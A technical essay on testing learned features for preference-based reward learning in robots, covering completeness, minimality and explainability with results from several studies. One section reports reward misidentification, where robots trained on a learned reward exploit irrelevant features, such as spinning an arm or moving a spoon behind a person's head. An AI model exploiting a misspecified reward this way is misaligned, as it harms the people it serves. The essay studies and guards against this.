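A more direct way to test whether a weighted sum is enough is to train a linear reward and a neural reward on the same features and answers, then compare their accuracy on unseen choices. The neural reward should have little advantage if the features already include the curves and combinations needed to represent the person's taste. The earlier feature set D would fail this test for its second owner, because a neural reward could fit that person's choices but a linear one could not.

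The CLEA study doesn't allow this comparison, because it reports accuracy for the neural reward and alignment for the linear one. The two measures can rank methods differently. For sounds, CLEA+VAE had the best alignment at every dimension, but a neural reward on its 128 features predicted 80% of choices, compared with about 95% for CLEA+AE.

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) provide such a comparison for features that people can read, in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*. Participants chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, based on facts such as the number of dependents and the years of life the transplant would add. The researchers trained separate models for each person on 70% of the answers and tested them on the rest. Their own two-stage model first passes each feature through a learned curve that only rises or only falls,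 then adds up the results. They also created five simulated decision-makers that used thresholds and other shortcuts.

| Model | 15 people | 40 people | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (logistic regression) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Neural network | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Two-stage | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

With real people, the neural network did slightly worse than the linear model. It can represent any weighted sum, so it probably did worse because it had too few answers to learn from, and we can conclude little from this result about whether the preferences were linear. The simulated decision-makers weren't linear, yet the neural network was only two percentage points better at predicting them. A small gap shows that a linear reward predicts about as well as a neural one with this much data, but it is weak evidence that people decide by adding up weighted features.

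If the linear reward's accuracy levels off as training answers are added while the neural one's keeps improving, the weighted sum is probably what limits the linear reward's accuracy. Adding a model of intermediate flexibility, like the two-stage one, can show whether a separate curve for each feature is enough or the features interact. If the reward is curved, Stanford's slides recommend a Gaussian process for up to about ten features and describe linear models as more practical in very high dimensions.

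### Counting the questions

An engineer usually wants to know how long a new user will have to answer questions before the system is good enough. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) propose measuring features this way in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*. They plot a predictor's loss, a measure of its errors, against the amount of data. They then choose a target loss, ε, and find how much data the predictor needs to reach it, which is the *ε sample complexity*. Older measures instead use the loss at a fixed amount of data.

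The two approaches can rank feature sets differently. Suppose that a linear reward reaches these accuracies on unseen choices:

| Answers | Feature set A | Feature set B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 60% |
| 20 | 78% | 68% |
| 50 | 82% | 85% |
| 100 | 83% | 92% |

With 20 answers, A is ten points better. To reach 80%, A needs about 35 answers and B about 41, so they are nearly equal. To reach 90%, B needs about 86 answers, and A may never reach it. Those 86 answers would take the user almost 40 minutes at the 27 seconds per question that Dennler and colleagues measured.

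The target should be based on the application and set before anyone looks at the curves. For a robot that picks a sound to play, 80% is probably enough, since the user can easily ask for another. The target also has to be achievable, so it should allow for how consistently people repeat their own answers. Since some people reach the target late or never, the share who reach it within, say, 30 questions is more informative than an average.

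### Is the reward model doing the work?

A good score may come more from the reward model than from the features. Language model researchers have the same problem with *probes*, small models trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal numbers. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

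Their *control task* gives each distinct word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by memorizing them. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On parts of speech, linear probes were about as accurate as neural ones and more selective. The random scores suggested earlier for checking a completeness test can serve as a control task for preferences, provided that some behaviours appear in both the training and test rankings. If a neural reward is five points more accurate than a linear one on both real preferences and random scores, the extra accuracy probably comes from memorization.

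*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks because the best possible model for one is a pure memorizer, which makes the task unlike natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that got 74% on random labels, only 20 points below its score on real ones. Judged by selectivity, it would have been the worst probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether random labels guarantee that the features play no part. This seems a serious worry for preferences, because features that give every behaviour a distinctive set of numbers make memorizing easy for any reward model. Low selectivity could therefore come from either the features or the reward model.

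More specific controls avoid some of this. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a state taken from one step of a language model's reasoning will lead to success when patched in elsewhere. Earlier steps succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognizing the step. One control shuffles the real labels among states from the same step, and all 50 probes in the main results beat it. An engineer who suspects that a reward for head movements has learned only that people like large movements could similarly shuffle the answers among pairs of movements with a similar difference in size.

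### Questions people can answer

The learned features also affect how hard the questions are to answer. People often struggle to choose between similar pieces of behaviour, so *CLARIFY* (2025) learns features that place two pieces far apart if people can clearly tell which is better, and uses the distances to choose questions. In its tests, this reduced unclear feedback by 20–40%.

This suggests comparing feature sets by using each one to choose questions, giving people a "can't tell" button, and counting how often they press it. Counts of questions usually give a hard choice the same weight as an easy one, and this measure would correct for that. But it shouldn't be the only measure, because people would have little reason to press the button if every question compared a good behaviour with an absurd one, and their answers would provide almost no information.

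### Do people add things up?

Using a linear reward means assuming that each extra unit of a feature is worth the same to people as the last, and that the worth of one feature does not depend on the others. Cousins and colleagues separate these two assumptions mathematically. If people's choices satisfy some consistency conditions, and the effect of changing two features together follows from the effects of changing each alone, then the reward is a sum of separate curves, one per feature. Making the curves straight lines requires a further assumption.

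Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 people in the United States about who should receive a kidney. Ten used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature. For example, some cared whether a patient had any dependents, but not how many. Others gave weight to time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Two participants did not fit the second assumption, because they said a patient's children mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young.

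In the same interviews, people rated descriptions of how they had made their decisions. Most gave their highest ratings to if-then rules and weighting features, and many chose weighting as the best match. They could say which features mattered more but not by how much. Keswani and colleagues trust these ratings less than the reasons people gave while deciding, because many participants confused how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide. Still, a weighted sum seems to be a fair first approximation for many people.

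A linear approximation can predict well and still be wrong, as it was for one participant in the study by Cousins and colleagues. According to the two-stage model, this person cared much more about the difference between no dependents and one than between one and two, and considered the years of life gained only if a patient had no dependents. The linear model missed both patterns, but it was 76% accurate, compared with 78% for the two-stage model. The linear model gets the direction right whenever one patient has dependents and the other has none. It goes wrong mainly when a second or third dependent has to be weighed against something else, and few test questions may depend on that comparison.

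Better features can fix both kinds of failure. Replacing the number of dependents with a feature that is 1 for any dependents and 0 for none lets a weighted sum represent the threshold, and a product of two features, as suggested earlier for tilt and closeness, can represent an interaction. Whether a weighted sum is enough therefore depends on the features as well as the person. But people have different thresholds, and some do count dependents, so a feature set that works for everyone may need several versions of the same feature.

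Some rules are beyond any feature set. One interviewee looked first at the years of life gained and turned to dependents only if the years were close. Suppose someone applies a similar rule with waiting time as the second feature, and counts a difference of less than three years of life as close:

| Patient | Years of life gained | Years waiting |
|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 1 |
| B | 12 | 3 |
| C | 10 | 5 |

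A and B are close on years of life, so this person picks B, who has waited longer. For the same reason they pick C over B. But A and C are four years apart, so they pick A over C. No reward function can reproduce these three choices, because a single score per patient would have to put B above A, C above B and A above C. A neural reward and a linear one would both fail here, so the gap between them would be close to zero. An engineer who looked only at the gap would conclude that the features were simple.

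## Testing minimality: few features, and none that are irrelevant

A feature set is minimal if it contains little beyond what a person's preferences require. A set is less minimal if it has many features, if its features repeat one another (*redundancy*), or if it carries information unrelated to the person's preferences (*irrelevance*). Dennler and colleagues measured only the number of features, but a set can be very small and still carry irrelevant information.

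### Small sets can still be cluttered

Suppose a robot describes each movement of the mug by a single number, the tilt plus half the swing of the elbow. Its owner cares about the tilt but not the elbow.

| Movement | Tilt | Elbow swing | The robot's only feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady mug, wide elbow | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Tilting mug, still elbow | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.45 |

The owner prefers the steady mug. To avoid tilt in general, the robot has to give its feature a negative weight, but then it prefers the tilting mug. No weight can remove elbow swing from the reward while keeping tilt in it. Making tilt and elbow swing separate features doubles the dimension, but the learner can then give elbow swing a weight of zero, so the larger set is better here.

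Redundant features usually do less harm than irrelevant ones. Recording the distance to the laptop in both centimetres and inches makes two features without adding anything irrelevant. But repeating a feature gives early answers more influence over its combined weight. In the Reddit experiment by Ellis and colleagues, five of the 11 features were readability formulas. If the five rise and fall together, and the learner starts out equally unsure about all 11 weights, its uncertainty about the combined weight on readability is √5, or about 2.2, times its uncertainty about any other feature's weight. Early answers will therefore change the readability weight the most. Some repetition is useful, though. If a camera and the joint sensors each measure the distance to the laptop with some error, averaging them gives a better estimate than either alone.

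An engineer can check for redundancy by trying to predict each feature from the others on new behaviours. A feature that the others predict almost perfectly is a candidate for removal. Removing a feature just because it varies little is riskier, since a few centimetres of clearance from a laptop can matter more than a wide swing of the elbow.

### The dimension sweep

To test how many features are enough, an engineer can train the same method at several sizes. Dennler and colleagues trained their feature learners at 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 dimensions. At each size they computed the area under the curve of the alignment score, which is the cosine between the estimated and reference weights.

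For minimality, they compared only the 8-dimensional sets. CLEA+AE came first for videos with 0.315, CLEA+VAE for sounds with 0.438, and CLEA for head movements with 0.284. All three leads were significant after a Bonferroni correction. The full sweep raises more questions, because CLEA+VAE shows opposite patterns for sounds and head movements:

| Dimension | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
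| CLEA+VAE, sounds | 0.438 | 0.343 | 0.236 | 0.198 | 0.175 |
| CLEA+VAE, head movements | 0.009 | 0.260 | 0.165 | 0.373 | 0.377 |
| Untrained network, head movements | 0.003 | 0.179 | 0.091 | 0.187 | 0.272 |

Both CLEA+VAE patterns recur in the second set of scores in the paper's appendix, where adding features lowers the score for sounds from 0.524 to 0.176 and raises the score for head movements from 0.000 to 0.423. This is probably because eight features capture most of what people care about in a sound, so more features only give the learner more weights to find, while head movements take more than eight features to describe.

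The scores for sounds may fall because of how they are calculated. The reference weights are the features of the person's favourite behaviour, so even a perfect estimate of the person's weights doesn't score 1. Under the assumptions used earlier (independent bell-shaped features and a favourite picked from 40 behaviours), a perfect estimate would score about 0.65, 0.50, 0.37, 0.26 and 0.19 at the five sizes. The actual scores for sounds fall in much the same way. If the answers came from real rankings, the measure could account for most of the decline. If a program generated the answers from the reference weights, this ceiling doesn't apply, and the decline probably reflects the extra weights to learn. Either way, the decline doesn't show that the added features were useless.

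Plain CLEA scored 0.284 on head movements with eight features, so CLEA+VAE's failure at that size doesn't show that eight are too few. The untrained network also improves with size, though it has learned nothing about people. Its features are random mixtures of the recording, and 128 mixtures are more likely than eight to preserve whatever people care about. Some of CLEA+VAE's improvement could have the same cause. CLEA+VAE's score of 0.377 at 128 dimensions is also about twice the ceiling of 0.19, so at least one assumption behind that ceiling must fail for head movements, possibly because many of the 128 features overlap.

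Dennler and colleagues tested completeness only at 128 dimensions and minimality only at 8. CLEA+AE did well on both tests for videos, but with a different network for each, so nobody knows how accurately a neural reward on the 8-dimensional feature set would predict people's choices.

### What an extra dimension costs

Each feature adds a weight to learn, and statistical theory gives an idea of the price. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study a learner that fits a linear reward to comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model. They assume that the true reward is linear in the features. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's error is then at most

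C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

Here d is the dimension, n is the number of comparisons, and C depends on neither. The error is in the estimated difference in reward between two options. If one route's true reward is 1 higher than another's and the learner estimates a difference of 1.3, the error for that pair is 0.3. The formula bounds the root mean square of these errors over the pairs the person compared.

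The error grows with the dimension because each weight gives the learner another way to fit noise in the answers, such as a careless choice. More comparisons reduce the error because the noise averages out, but halving the error takes four times as many answers.

If we ignore the term log(1/δ), the same guarantee takes 16 times as many comparisons with 128 features as with 8. Including the term, which is about 3 when δ = 0.05, lowers the ratio to 131/11, or about 12. If 20 answers are enough for 8 features, 128 features need roughly 240 to 320. At 27 seconds per answer, the person would spend about two hours instead of nine minutes.

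Adding features could require more answers than √(d/n) suggests, because C increases with the length of the longest feature vector, and extra features tend to lengthen the vectors. It could also require fewer. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on √(d/n) by more than a constant factor in the worst case, but many cases are easier. Exact copies of a feature add no new direction to learn, and fewer answers can be enough when most weights are known to be zero.

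When Zhu and colleagues extend their guarantee to rankings, n is the number of rankings. Ten rankings of five behaviours therefore give n = 10, even though they contain 100 pairs.

At first sight, the bound conflicts with the scores for head movements, which rise with dimension. But it applies only to sets that can express the person's reward exactly. A smaller set may lack something, and no number of answers will remove the resulting error. The best size therefore depends on how many answers are available. Suppose the squared error is the sum of a part due to missing information and a part equal to d/n:

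| Dimension | Part due to missing information | Total with 20 answers | Total with 100 answers | Total with 2,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 0.20 | 1.80 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| 128 | 0.10 | 6.50 | 1.38 | 0.16 |

The best size is 8 with 20 answers, 32 with 100 and 128 with 2,000. So an engineer should decide how many questions a new user will answer, then compare sizes by their accuracy on unseen choices after that many answers. Because a single network can fail for no obvious reason, the engineer should train several at each size. If several sizes do about equally well, the smallest is the natural choice.

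### When an irrelevant feature gets the credit

The bound covers only pairs like those the person compared. If an apple is next to the laptop in every question, the learner can predict every answer correctly and still steer around the apple when someone moves it to the other end of the desk.

Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four options in which always picking the one with the highest estimated reward causes an average loss of at least 0.1, however many comparisons the learner has. They address this by subtracting an allowance for uncertainty from each option's estimated reward, which makes the robot avoid options unlike those the person has compared.

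Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measured how bad such errors can get. They used three simulated tasks: moving the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching a person's itch. For each task, a program with a known reward answered 52,326 comparisons. They trained a neural reward model on these answers, then trained one robot to maximize the learned reward and, for comparison, another to maximize the true reward.

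| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on unseen pairs | Success of robot trained on learned reward | Success of robot trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave a higher score to the unsuccessful robot than to the successful one, so the training had worked, but towards the wrong goal.

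In the reaching task, eight of the 13 inputs were irrelevant, including the speeds at which the joints turned. High speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, so the learned reward slightly favoured speed, and the robot folded its arm and spun. A small weight can cause this behaviour because its effect depends on the feature's range. If a speed stays between 0 and 1 in the training data, a weight of 0.05 adds at most 0.05 to the reward, but a robot that spins at a speed of 100 gets a reward of 5 from it. Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant inputs step by step, and the robot improved almost in proportion to the number removed.

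Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help with feeding, because the misleading input, the spoon's position relative to the mouth, was relevant. The spoon nearly always approached from the front, so "further back is better" fitted the answers about as well as "closer to the mouth is better". The robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. For scratching, performance rose sharply when Tien and colleagues added a feature that recorded whether the robot had just scratched successfully, although this could already be worked out from the other inputs. A good feature can be worth having even if it makes the set larger and more redundant.

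More comparisons helped with feeding, where success rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 60% with 52,326. Success rose only from 4% to 10% for reaching, and from 0% to 1% for scratching. In a simulated running task, where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the learned reward was roughly right with 7,140 or more comparisons.

These robots had a million training steps to find behaviour that the learned reward overrated, far more opportunity than a robot with a fixed catalogue has.

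In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid-world tasks with deliberately misleading features. In three of them, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. In examples where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, still water is a sign of success, but the water would also settle if the agent stopped anywhere else.

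Chen and colleagues also tried a different way of asking people for comparisons. Their method picks the behaviour whose place in the ranking would be most informative to the learner. The person compares it with others until its place is clear, and the method derives further comparisons from the completed order. In one task with lava to avoid, this raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7. The evidence is modest, with five runs per method and p-values that they don't consider strong. The methods differed mainly in how many of the five runs learned the misleading goal, which the averages don't show, so an engineer should repeat the training and count such failures.

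### Tests for irrelevance

The most direct test is to change only the suspected factor. In a simulator, the engineer can replay one movement with the apple in different places and see whether the reward changes. If moving the apple changes the reward by 0.4, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the owner will choose one movement over the other 60% of the time, even though the owner considers them identical. For a robot arm with seven joints, the engineer can often move the elbow while the hand follows the same path. Edited videos are less reliable, because a network may respond to traces of the editing.

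The same test works on the features before anyone trains a reward. If they change when the apple moves, they carry information about its position. A linear regression can show whether that information is easy to extract, as in the recovery test for completeness, but here the aim is for the regression to fail. The apple's position must be random, or the regression could predict it from the laptop's position. Finding this information is only a warning, because a reward can still ignore it.

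Another option is to remove features one at a time and retrain the reward each time. Bobu and colleagues recommend selecting a subset when a feature set is too large. But if two features are copies of each other, removing either one changes nothing, so an engineer might delete both and lose something the owner cares about. It is safer to delete one, retrain, and test the rest again. The method also suits hand-written features better than learned ones. In a learned set, each number may mix tilt with elbow swing, so deleting one removes some of both.

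Deleting a relevant feature can make the reward rely on irrelevant ones. In another version of the feeding task, Tien and colleagues hid all information about the food. The reward then put weight on a joint angle and other irrelevant inputs, and success fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way.

A third approach is to test the reward on *shifted data*, in which the suspected factor no longer correlates with what people like. In one task from Chen and colleagues, the agent must fetch a key. Most keys are yellow during training, but at test time keys and other objects can be any colour. With real people, the engineer can collect one set of comparisons with the apple beside the laptop and another with the apple elsewhere. If the reward is much less accurate on the second set, this suggests that it relies on the apple.

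Ordinary test data can even favour the worse reward. Tien and colleagues compared a reward trained on error-free answers with one trained on answers that contained a few mistakes, using the EPIC distance to the true reward:

| Answers used for training | Distance on training behaviour | Distance on behaviour after optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| With a few mistakes | 0.136 | 0.164 |

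The reward trained on mistakes looks better on the behaviour in the training data and worse on the behaviour that robots reach. The differences are small and are averaged over three runs. A larger reward network also looked better than a smaller one on training behaviour (a distance of 0.210 against 0.233) and worse after optimization (0.707 against 0.598).

All of these tests require the engineer to suspect a particular factor or at least have a list of candidates. People can help identify these factors.

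### Asking people which features matter

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, ask people which of two options they prefer, which value of each feature they prefer, and what mattered to their choice. They treat every feature the person doesn't mention as irrelevant to that choice and swap its values to create new comparisons.

For example, suppose a person prefers a mushroom with features (0, 1) to one with features (10, 2) and mentions only the first feature. The program adds a comparison in which (0, 2) beats (10, 1). The preferred mushroom has the lower value on the second feature in the original pair and the higher value in the new one, so together the pairs give the learner no evidence that the second feature matters. With five unmentioned features, one answer can produce up to 31 new comparisons.

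In simulations with six features, this method needed fewer comparisons than ordinary preference learning, especially when only one feature mattered. Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people, 12 for each type of question, and found a similar pattern. People who described what mattered weren't significantly slower or more frustrated than those who only chose, though with 12 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. People who gave a preference on every feature did take longer and were more frustrated.

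However, Peng and colleagues gave participants rules for scoring mushrooms and asked them to answer by those rules, not by their own tastes. The study therefore shows that people can report which features matter when they have been told, but not that they know which features matter to their own preferences.

Silence about a feature is also weak evidence that it is irrelevant. Suppose the mug's owner compares two equally fast movements, one with a tilt of 0.1 and a closeness to the laptop of 0.1, and the other with 0.5 and 0.7. The owner picks the first "because it's steadier". Swapping the closeness values, which the owner didn't mention, gives (0.1, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.1), and the program records the steadier movement as preferred again. With the owner's weights of −4 and −3, the rewards are −2.5 and −2.3, so the owner would pick the other movement 55% of the time. The robot learns to disregard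 the laptop when it is trained on the new comparison.

Peng and colleagues reduce this risk by swapping only the values in the pair the person saw, instead of assuming that an unmentioned feature never matters. An engineer could reduce it further by showing people some of the swapped pairs and checking whether they agree with the program's answers. The method also needs features that people can name and a program can swap. If one learned feature mixes tilt with elbow swing, "it's steadier" doesn't identify a feature to keep.

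### The information bottleneck

The *information bottleneck* is a formal version of minimality that counts information instead of features. It uses *mutual information*, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The aim is to find features that minimize

I(behaviour; features) − μ · I(features; preferences)

The first term is the information the features keep about the behaviour, and the second is the information they keep about what the person cares about. μ sets how many extra bits about the behaviour are worth keeping, at most, to gain one bit about what the person cares about.

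Suppose a mug is either upright or not and either clear of the laptop or not, with all four combinations equally likely. The mug also has one of eight equally likely colours. A full description takes 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 bits, and the owner cares about the first two.

| Feature set | Dimension | Bits about the behaviour | Bits the owner cares about | Score at μ = 2 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
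| Upright only | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Upright and clear | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Upright and clear, two copies of each | 4 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| One code number for upright, clear and colour | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

The code number has only one dimension but scores worst, because three of its five bits describe the colour. The duplicated set scores as well as the original because copies add no information. The bottleneck penalizes irrelevant information but not dimension or redundancy, so an engineer who worries about the number of questions still has to count features.

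Mutual information is hard to estimate for real features. A network that gives every recording its own exact list of decimals can in principle keep unlimited information about it, so practical methods add noise to the features. Variational autoencoders do this, and their penalty for departing from a bell-shaped distribution limits how many bits the features can hold. But they use those bits to reconstruct the recording, which may contain far more information about the elbow than about the laptop.

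The bottleneck also defines relevance by correlation in the data. If the apple always lies beside the laptop, closeness to the apple contains as much information about the owner's choices as closeness to the laptop does. The formula then rates both as equally relevant, and favours closeness to the apple if that takes less information to describe. Only comparisons in which the apple and the laptop lie apart can show which one the owner cares about.

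## Testing explainability: can people see what the features mean?

If the owner could see that the robot was steering around the apple, they could point out the mistake without waiting for a question that separates the apple from the laptop. Explainable features let people spot a missing or wrong feature before the robot acts. They also let people answer direct questions about the features. In the mug example, one comparison shifted the odds between two sets of weights by a factor of about 2.4. Asking "Do you mind how close the mug passes to your laptop?" would settle the same point in one answer, provided the robot has a feature that fits that description.

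Bobu and colleagues point out in their survey that watching a robot misbehave rarely reveals the reason. With a robot such as a self-driving car, people may also be unable to wait for a failure. They therefore recommend tools that let people inspect and correct a robot's features before deployment.

The owner might ask why the robot took the detour, B, rather than the direct route, A. According to *Explainable AI* (Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, 2017), most researchers who study explanation think every why-question contains such a contrast, even if the speaker leaves it out. For example, "because he was hot" doesn't explain why someone opened a window rather than turning on the air conditioning. With a linear reward, the contrast is easy to compute by multiplying the difference in each feature between the two routes by that feature's weight.

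| Feature | B minus A | Contribution with all three features | Contribution without the laptop feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | −0.4 | −0.8 | +1.0 |
| Tilt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Closeness to laptop | −0.6 | +1.8 | – |
| Total | | +1.0 | +1.0 |

With all three features, the robot can explain that the detour is slower but stays clear of the laptop. Without the laptop feature, it would say that it took the detour because the detour is slower, and an owner who likes speed would object immediately. The explanation reveals a fault that the owner's answer to this pair can't, because both rewards predict the same 73% for it.

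With 128 learned features, the same calculation might attribute the choice to features 17 and 92, which mean nothing to the owner until someone connects them to things the owner recognizes.

### Is explanation almost free?

Bobu and colleagues consider explanation almost free once the robot can label its behaviour with values translated into the person's features.

This works fairly well for finding a missing feature. Suppose the robot's features contain nothing about the laptop, and an engineer fits the map to the owner's labels. The most accurate prediction the map can make is then the average closeness, say 0.4, for every movement. The owner would see two videos labelled "closeness to laptop 0.4", one of the mug passing over the keyboard and one of it passing well clear, and would know something was wrong.

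This test works less well for an irrelevant feature. Suppose the robot's features include tilt, closeness to the laptop and distance from the apple. The map recovers tilt and closeness perfectly, so every label is correct. But the learned reward may also depend on distance from the apple. Two movements with identical labels could then differ in reward by 0.4, and the owner couldn't tell why from the labels.

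An engineer can check for this by fitting a regression that predicts the learned reward from the translated values. If those values account for only 75% of the variation in reward, the other 25% comes from something the labels don't express in this form.

The labels also cover only the features that somebody thought to name. The engineer can't rely on features learned without human supervision to match human concepts, either. Bobu and colleagues note that such matches come mainly from spurious correlation. They rate hand-written features as highly interpretable, but learned ones as possibly interpretable to the system's designer. The designer may understand a translation that an ordinary owner can't follow.

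### Explanation by example

Dennler and colleagues tested a way of explaining features without naming them. In *explanation by example*, the system shows a person familiar cases that lie close to a new one in the feature set. For instance, if someone's favourite searching signal is a video of a radar sweep, the robot might show them a map that an earlier user had chosen. The person could infer that the features group videos that suggest searching.

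Their measure scores each person by the highest cosine similarity between that person's favourite signal from the ranking study and any signal that earlier users had designed. This score is on the same scale as the alignment score.

CLEA scored highest for videos, with 0.239, and CLEA+VAE for head movements, with 0.307. For sounds, Dennler and colleagues rank CLEA first in the main text, but in their appendix it is level with CLEA+AE at about 0.25. These leads were significant after a Bonferroni correction, and the choice of feature set accounted for 28% to 36% of the variation in scores. But the scores are low. A similarity of 0.239 corresponds to an angle of 76 degrees, where 0 degrees would be a perfect match and 90 degrees would be no similarity.

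They also compared the nearest images that different 8-dimensional feature sets gave for four videos that designers had chosen:

| Signal | Nearest image with autoencoder features | Nearest image with CLEA features |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | Similar layout to the original picture of a robot | Another robot, or a similar flashing pattern |
| Searching | Similar square layout | Another map-like image |
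| Has information | Another lightbulb | Books, or a pin marking a location |
| Has item | Nothing to do with having an item | A container |

This is more informative than the scores, because readers can judge the matches for themselves. CLEA's neighbours seem to share a meaning with the original more often. The lightbulb example is less clear, since many people would find another lightbulb a better match than a book. Four examples are also too few to show how often each method finds a good match.

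A single example can be ambiguous too. A radar sweep and a map might be close together in feature space because both suggest searching or because both are mostly green. Showing the person several neighbours, along with a green video that is far from both, would help them tell which explanation is right.

### What the score can't show

The test judged each feature set's examples using that set's own numbers, and nobody asked the participants whether the examples explained anything. A network that gave every behaviour the same numbers would score a perfect 1, even though its examples would be useless.

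Using the feature sets to pick the behaviours that people ranked may also have helped CLEA. Each behaviour was the nearest neighbour of an earlier user's design in one of the sets, so a favourite was likely to be close to an earlier design in at least that set. If the variants of CLEA have similar neighbours, a behaviour picked using one variant would tend to raise the scores of the others.

Some similarity arises by chance. If there are 25 earlier designs and 128 independent features, each centred on zero with the same spread, a completely random behaviour has an average similarity of about 0.17 to the nearest design. With 8 features, the average would be about 0.65, because there are fewer directions in which two behaviours can differ. Scores for feature sets of different sizes are therefore not comparable, and 0.239 may be only a little better than chance. Real features overlap, which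 would raise the chance level further.

The score also depends on where the features are centred. Two behaviours with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding 10 to every number turns them into (11, 10) and (10, 11), which have a similarity of about 0.995. This shift doesn't change which behaviour any linear reward ranks higher, because it adds the same amount to the reward of both.

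CLEA's training doesn't determine where its features are centred. Its triplet loss uses only distances between behaviours, which don't change when the features of every behaviour shift by the same amount. Two CLEA networks could therefore have equal losses and equally good linear rewards, yet score 0 and 0.995 on the same pair. CLEA's low scores suggest that its features weren't far off centre, but even a small shift matters. In the random example with 128 features, if each feature has a spread of 1, adding 0.3 to all of them raises the chance level from 0.17 to about 0.25, as high as the winning score for sounds.

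### Changing the scale changes the neighbour

Centring the features doesn't remove every arbitrary choice. Suppose a robot describes sounds by their loudness and pitch, both measured from the average:

| Sound | Loudness | Pitch | Similarity to favourite | Similarity after dividing loudness by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 3 | 1 | – | – |
| Chime | 3 | −1 | 0.80 | −0.83 |
| Whistle | 0 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.96 |

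The change of scale makes the whistle the nearest example instead of the chime. Multiplying a linear reward's weight on loudness by 10 would keep its choices exactly the same despite the new scale. The robot would therefore explain the same preference differently.

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) analyses this problem in recommender systems. These systems often give each user and each item a list of numbers, multiply the two lists entry by entry, and add up the results to predict what the user will like. Some training methods allow any entry to grow for all the items if it shrinks for all the users by the same factor. This changes the cosine similarities between items without changing the predictions. In one extreme case, every item has a similarity of 0 to every other item.

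They proved this for linear models and expect similar or worse problems in deep networks. In a simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups, several reasonable choices of scale produced very different patterns of similarity. A linear reward allows the same choice of scale, with the person's weights in place of the user's numbers.

Steck and colleagues suggest training the model on cosine similarity from the start, or standardizing the data before training. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the problem comes from not normalizing the features. If every behaviour's feature vector must have length 1, the features can no longer be rescaled arbitrarily, and cosine similarity and Euclidean distance rank neighbours identically.

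Dennler and colleagues trained CLEA on Euclidean distance and describe no such restriction on length, so the two measures can disagree. If a person's favourite is at (1, 0), an example at (10, 0) is closer than one at (1, 1) by cosine similarity, but much farther away by Euclidean distance. Forcing every list to length 1 would remove the disagreement, but if the lists for a quiet chirp and a loud one differed only in length, they would become identical, even for someone who can't stand loud sounds.

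A simpler option for an explanation aimed at one person is to multiply each feature by that person's weight, then find the example closest to their favourite by Euclidean distance. Adding a constant to a feature doesn't change these distances. Dividing loudness by 10 doesn't change them either, because the weight on loudness grows by the same factor. The nearest example then resembles the favourite in the ways that matter most to this person's reward, as far as the learner has estimated it.

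### Easy features crowd out hard ones

A feature set can contain what a person cares about and still produce examples that hide it. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks on lists of 32 zeros and ones. Each network had to report an easy feature, the value of one particular entry, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks learned to report both perfectly on new lists.

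Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in the network's internal numbers each feature accounted for. The easy feature accounted for far more. When they reduced the internal numbers to the two directions with the most variation, the network's answers were still perfect on the easy feature but no better than chance on the hard one. Beating chance on the hard feature took at least four directions.

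This also distorted similarity comparisons. Two networks that both computed hard features looked less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones. Cosine distance gave much the same pattern.

In a robot's videos, it is probably easy to detect a square layout and hard to recognise a map. If layout dominates the features, the nearest example to a map will be another square picture, even if the features also distinguish maps from other pictures. So the autoencoder's features may contain information about maps even though the nearest example was a square picture, and a reward network could use that information to predict choices well.

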